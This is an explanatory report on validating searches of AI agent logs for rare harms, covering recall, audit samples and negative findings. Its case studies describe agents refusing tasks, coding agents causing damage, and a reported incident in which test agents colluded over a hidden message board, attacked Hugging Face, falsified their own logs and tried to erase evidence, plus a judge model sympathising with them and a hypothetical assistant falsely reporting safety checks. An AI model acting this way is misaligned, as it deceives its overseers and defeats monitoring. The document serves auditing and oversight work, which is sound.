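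An average score can hide this sensitivity to wording. Velev and Spitz tested search models on queries with several versions of the accompanying instructions, and recorded the average score and the average of each query's worst score. BM25 scored 0.77 on the first measure and 0.28 on the second, while the best model, GritLM, scored 0.95 and 0.75. The relevant documents could change with the instructions, so some of the drop reflects a failure to follow the instructions rather than sensitivity to wording.

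Agreement between queries is much weaker evidence than disagreement. BM25 ignores word order, so "valve stuck" and "stuck valve" always return the same reports and miss the same ones. Running the same model again has a similar problem. When Mahmud asked three models to judge each piece of code five times, about 93% of the items got five identical verdicts, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy. A change that makes a model more consistent can also make it less accurate, as *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) found for one model that had to choose between categories with equivalent descriptions.

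Rewording helps most when the new query uses different vocabulary and, ideally, is written by a different person. The agent's third query, "valve jammed open", returned 15 relevant reports, 14 of which the first two queries had already found. The capture-recapture estimate is now about one more missed report (13 × 1 ÷ 14), but 22 relevant reports are still missing, and some may use a nickname that none of the three queries contains.

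## How should a search on a safety question be validated?

The answer to a safety question is often a negative finding, such as "no agent deceived a user" or "no patient had this side effect". The finding's value depends on the search's recall, which the searcher usually doesn't know. The events are also rare, so a single miss can make the answer false.

### What a negative finding is worth

Suppose the plant's engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that one session in the logs of an AI assistant contains a dangerous act. A search of the logs finds nothing. If p is the starting probability and r is the chance that the search would have found the session, then:

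chance that the session exists anyway = p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

| Chance of finding the session (r) | Chance that it exists after a negative finding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

A search with 30% recall therefore gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. It gives more if the act would have happened several times and the misses are independent. With five such sessions and a 30% chance of finding each, the chance that they exist despite a negative finding falls to 4%. If all five use the same wording and the search either matches it or doesn't, the chance stays at 15%.

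The value of r also depends on more than the search:

chance of finding an event = chance that a record exists in the collection × chance that the search returns it × chance that the judge recognises it

If these are 90%, 80% and 90%, the result is 65%, although a test of the search alone would give 80%.

If a search found no relevant items, its recall is zero if any exist and undefined if none do. An audit sample can still put an upper bound on how many the search missed, but it can't support a claim such as "recall is at least 90%". That requires known or planted relevant items.

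### A keyword scanner that missed refusals

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a log search from start to finish. The guide comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several other organisations. In its main example, AI agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The researchers read some transcripts and saw that agents sometimes refused key steps as too dangerous.

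To find out how common this was, the researchers built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models and searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals. But when they reviewed the results, they saw that refusals varied widely, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Anyone who trusted the keyword count would have blamed too many failures on a lack of skill and underestimated what the models could do.

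The researchers replaced the keywords with a language model that reads each whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The model assigns one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or critical refusal (never attempting it). In early trials, the model sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

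A researcher then labelled a validation set by hand. The guide reports an F1 score of 0.998 for separating refusals from other transcripts, and 99.0% accuracy across the four labels. On 400 transcripts, that is about one mistake in identifying refusals and four in assigning labels.

These are excellent scores, but they don't show how many refusals the final scanner misses. The guide names GPT-5 as the model under validation but then gives scores for Sonnet 4, although it advises readers to validate again whenever they change the model. The researchers also used the validation set to improve the scanner. When they reviewed the results, they noticed agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same set. That set is no longer a fair test of the scanner, just as an audit sample is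 no longer a fair test of a search it has been used to improve.

Dubois and colleagues advise also reviewing a sample of the non-detections when a scanner flags only positive cases. Suppose a scanner for refusals flags 247 of the 1,247 transcripts and clears the other 1,000. Reading all 247 measures precision but doesn't reveal any refusals the scanner missed. If a reviewer reads a random 100 of the cleared transcripts and finds no refusals, we can say with 95% confidence that the scanner missed at most 28.

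### Large studies check precision more closely than recall

The imbalance between checks on precision and checks on recall also appears in much larger log searches. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents for episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, it checked whether the quoted evidence supported each one, and kept 16,118 (53.9%). The first pass had often flagged behaviour that the model classed as a fault but the developer had accepted, or had blamed the agent for failures whose cause was unclear from the log.

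Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% to be genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). There is less evidence on completeness. Two annotators rated 30 sessions from 0, for missing valid episodes, to 2, for capturing all of them. A rating of 1 doesn't measure how many episodes the search missed, so the average of 1.77 can't be read as 88% recall. Between about 12% and 23% of the ratings were below 2, depending on how many were 0 and how many were 1. The second pass can also discard genuine episodes, so an audit of this kind of search should sample the rejected candidates (13,778 here) as well as the sessions where the model found nothing.

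This uncertainty matters most for the rarest result. Tang and colleagues report that 90.5% of the episodes cost developers only effort and trust, and that 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. But the model's severity labels matched the experts' on only 64 of 100 test episodes. If the model had missed such damage in one in a thousand of the other episodes, there would be 16 more cases, and the total would more than double. The percentages for common problems are much less sensitive to such errors.

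The logs are also incomplete. When a developer fixes the agent's code without comment, there is no objection to find, and Tang and colleagues note that this hides small coding errors more often than broken instructions. They warn against treating the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are safe. In the few episodes with a visible resolution, the agent usually corrected itself only after the developer objected, so much of the safety depended on developers catching problems.

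Reading every session with a model can be too expensive, so some systems search in two stages. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 252,557 agent sessions for specific kinds of bad behaviour to build tests for other models. A program first looks for patterns such as error messages, keywords or a certain order of events. An inexpensive language model then reads only the matches. Both human annotators confirmed the behaviour in 84% of a sample of the resulting test cases.

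This design suits a team that needs examples, since it can stop when it has enough. It supports a negative finding less well, because the second stage can't recover a session the program missed. Min and colleagues exclude behaviours that would require a person or a model to read every session. Even within that scope, the first version of the search could produce a test set for only three of nine behaviours that were new to the system, and revision made this possible for five more. If the first search for a new behaviour finds nothing, the search pattern may well be at fault.

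A model can also decide what to look for. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), some agents read a sample of logs and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every log. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to search for, as long as they appear in the sample. If ten of 10,000 logs contain a behaviour, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

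Manglik and colleagues also measured how much of the known evidence each system found, but the list of known evidence came from those same systems. Because the score is not an independent measure, they left it out of their main comparison. As with pooling, a problem that every system missed would not lower any system's score.

### How METR searched the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers searched the records during six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study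 the risks of AI.

The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. To check how complete this set was, they used a separate record, a copy of the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack. Only 3 of those 15 came from an agent they could find in the transcripts.

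With such a small sample, the true share could have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and found the author for 25% of them. After allowing for authors that the tracing had overlooked, it estimated that the 285 transcripts, which had been collected specifically to investigate the attack, held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that contained the message board's address followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. It supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, many of them new. The researchers tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action in which an agent wrote the message for 93 of them and the likely author of six more, leaving one unexplained.

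The terms behind the first set had also included the board's address, so sensible keywords did not guarantee a complete set. Only the comparison with the message board showed how much was missing. The address was still a good keyword for finding agents that used the board, because an agent could hardly use the board without it. A keyword search is most trustworthy when the behaviour can't happen without the keyword. Searching for "sorry" is a less trustworthy way to find refusals, because a model can refuse without saying it.

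METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 successes in 100 give a lower limit of about 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90% of the board activity.

The test would also miss an agent that took part without using the board, because the search selected transcripts that mentioned the board and the test messages came from it. METR looked for other channels and found several, including files that agents shared through outside services. It believes these carried a small minority of the communication.

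### What METR's negative findings cover

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the researchers could read only selected parts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour. Several of these searches had negative results. A search for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack returned ten candidates, of which three to six were real, and in each of those the agent considered a warning but did nothing. Other searches found no agent that had successfully deleted a message, and only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people.

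The investigation also shows how such sweeps can fail:

- An early sweep for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified parts of their own logs. The researchers discovered this in a follow-up and added a sweep for it.
- The new sweep found 96 transcripts with falsified entries but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.
- A sweep for other communication channels missed one that turned up in the sweep for deleted messages.
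- At least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their logs under a narrow reading of the definition. Earlier estimates with a looser definition were around 50%.

The known misses gave METR a reason to describe its figure of 96 as a minimum. Recall can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many other cases there were. Checking a random sample of what the sweep had cleared would have helped estimate that number. For transcripts of this length, a team could sample short segments, but the resulting bound on misses would apply only to segments, and a behaviour that builds up over many hours could still be missed.

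Some findings also went unused after the search returned them. The researchers did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps. Their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which often did not highlight the most important results. "We found no example" can therefore mean that the model found none, that it found one and left it out of a summary, or that nobody read the page describing it. A report on a log search should state which results people read.

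The choice of judge was also a problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not see the model lie in its analysis but could not rule this out. METR did see it adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model did not clearly describe this as deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An audit judged by the same model would probably share this bias.

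A negative finding also applies only to the period searched. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the period ended. METR acknowledges that its finding that no agent succeeded in editing its past logs applies mainly to that one week, and says it can't rule out later success.

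### Why medicine's 95% is not enough for a rare harm

Medical reviewers have the advantage of a numerical target, such as the 95% recall in the screening tests described earlier, although few report testing their searches. A 95% target makes sense when many studies contribute to one estimate. If a review averages the results of 20 trials, missing one will usually change the answer only slightly. In the tests where reviewers reached the right conclusion with less than half of the studies, the studies also contributed to one estimate, since each measured the accuracy of the same medical test.

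A single study may contain the only report of a rare side effect. If misses were random, a search with 95% recall would have a 5% chance of missing that study, but they may not be random. A paper might mention the side effect in one table and leave it out of the abstract, so a person or model that screens abstracts would tend to reject the papers that matter, and overall recall could still be 95%. For a question about harm, reviewers should therefore test the search on known reports of harm and give recall on those reports separately.

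Finding no cases in the records also leaves room for a real risk. If none of 300 patients had a side effect, the true rate could still be up to about 1%, by the rule of three. If doctors record only 60% of cases and the search finds 80% of those, the chance of finding any given case is 48%, and the limit becomes:

3 ÷ (300 × 0.48) = 2.1%

The calculation assumes that the 60% and 80% apply to this side effect. If doctors don't recognise it as an effect of the drug, they may record almost none of the cases, and then the records can't provide a useful limit.

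### When records are disguised, altered or missing

Searches ordinarily miss items because of awkward wording or a weak index. If someone wants an item to stay hidden, a search's past performance becomes a poor guide, because that person can choose whatever form the search handles worst. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, so that the log showed a command other than the one the system had run, or a made-up result. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR notes that more ambitious tampering might be impossible to detect from the transcript alone.

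Records also disappeared without anyone hiding them. METR estimates that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their software environments were reset. The loss may not be random, because some agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence.

The main validation methods differ in how well they withstand this:

| Method | If relevant records are disguised | If relevant records are missing |
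|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Works if the judges can see through the disguise | Covers only the records that remain |
| Planted items | Work for the disguises that the team thought to imitate | Reveal losses only if they affect the planted items too |
| Overlap between searches | Can fail if one disguise defeats every search | Gives no information |
| Known items from a separate record | Work for those items | Can reveal the gap |

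An attacker who knows the query can write text that it won't match, but can't predict which excluded items a random audit sample will include. To preserve this advantage, the team should copy the collection before drawing the sample. Judges will still pass a falsified log that looks entirely normal, however many logs they read, and the bound will then be wrong. They need a second source to compare the log with, such as the records of the system that carried out the command.

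Separate records were the most effective defence in the Hugging Face case. Agents often edited the log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which another mechanism had recorded. The message board was less secure because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR could not rule out that it had been altered by then, although it thought this unlikely. The safest log is one the agent can add to but can't read, edit or delete.

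Tampering with tool descriptions creates a similar problem for tool search. A changed description can push a suitable tool out of the results or bring an unsuitable one to the top, even if the search software stays the same. Any recall measured before the change applies only to the old catalogue. A team can keep an approved copy of each description, block changes until someone has reviewed them, and rerun a fixed set of test requests after every update. These steps protect against unnoticed changes but not against a description that was already misleading when the team approved it. Running a required safety check automatically before each command is still stronger protection.

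Text in the collection can also influence a model that reads it, as when METR's analysis model took on the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. When tampering is possible, people should therefore judge at least part of the sample themselves, looking at what an agent did before reading its explanation.

### A validation plan for a log search

Suppose the plant's AI assistant can now operate valves. Before it opens one, it must run a check that nobody is working on the pipe. The plant has 20,000 session logs from July to September and wants to know whether the assistant ever told staff that this check was complete when it was not. The team writes down its plan before it searches:

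| Element | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the assistant, in any session from 1 July to 30 September, report a safety check that it had not completed? |
| Standard | A session is relevant if the assistant states or implies that a check is complete and the checking system has no record of it. |
| Collection | All 20,000 sessions, copied to storage that the assistant can't change. The number of sessions must match the server's own count. |
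| Frozen search | Return every session in which a valve moved, according to the valve controller, and every other session that a language model flags. The model version and prompt are fixed. |
| Test sessions | 36 sessions with false reports of each of four kinds: stated openly, implied, buried in a long session, and worded with the crew's nicknames. |
| Sample | 1,000 excluded sessions, drawn at random after the search has run. |
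| Judges | Two engineers who don't know which sessions the search returned. They judge separately and settle disagreements with a third. |

The team develops the search on examples other than the test sessions. It then runs the search on the test sessions and reports recall separately for each kind. It also mixes the test sessions in with the sessions that the engineers read, to measure how often the engineers recognise a false report.

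Suppose the search returns 400 sessions and excludes 19,600. The engineers judge all 400, the sample of 1,000 and the 144 test sessions. At five minutes per session, this takes each engineer about 129 hours. They recognise every test session and find no false report in the real sessions.

The team wants 95% confidence overall, so it allows a 2.5% chance of error for the sample and another 2.5% for the engineers' judgments. If the engineers find no relevant sessions in a sample of 1,000, at most 70 of the excluded sessions are relevant. If they also recognise all 36 test sessions of each kind, they can be expected to recognise at least 90% of each kind. They might still overlook some false reports, which raises the limit from 70 to about 78. A sample of 300 would have saved each engineer 58 hours, but it would have raised the limit before this correction from 70 to 237.

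Even the larger sample can't rule out a few misses. If five of the excluded sessions contained a false report, the sample would still have a 77% chance of missing all five. The search therefore returns every session in which a valve moved, and the engineers read all of them. Sampling uncertainty then applies only to sessions where a false report could not have led the assistant to open a valve on someone at work.

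If the sample contains a false report, the answer to the question becomes yes, and the limit on missed sessions rises from 70 to 106 before the correction for judging. The team can then revise the search, but must draw a new sample to test it.

If the sample is clean, the team states that it found no false reports in the 400 sessions returned or the 1,000 sampled. With 95% confidence, at most 78 of the 19,600 excluded sessions (0.4%) contain one. This limit assumes that the logs and the checking system's records are complete, and that real false reports are no harder to recognise than the test sessions.
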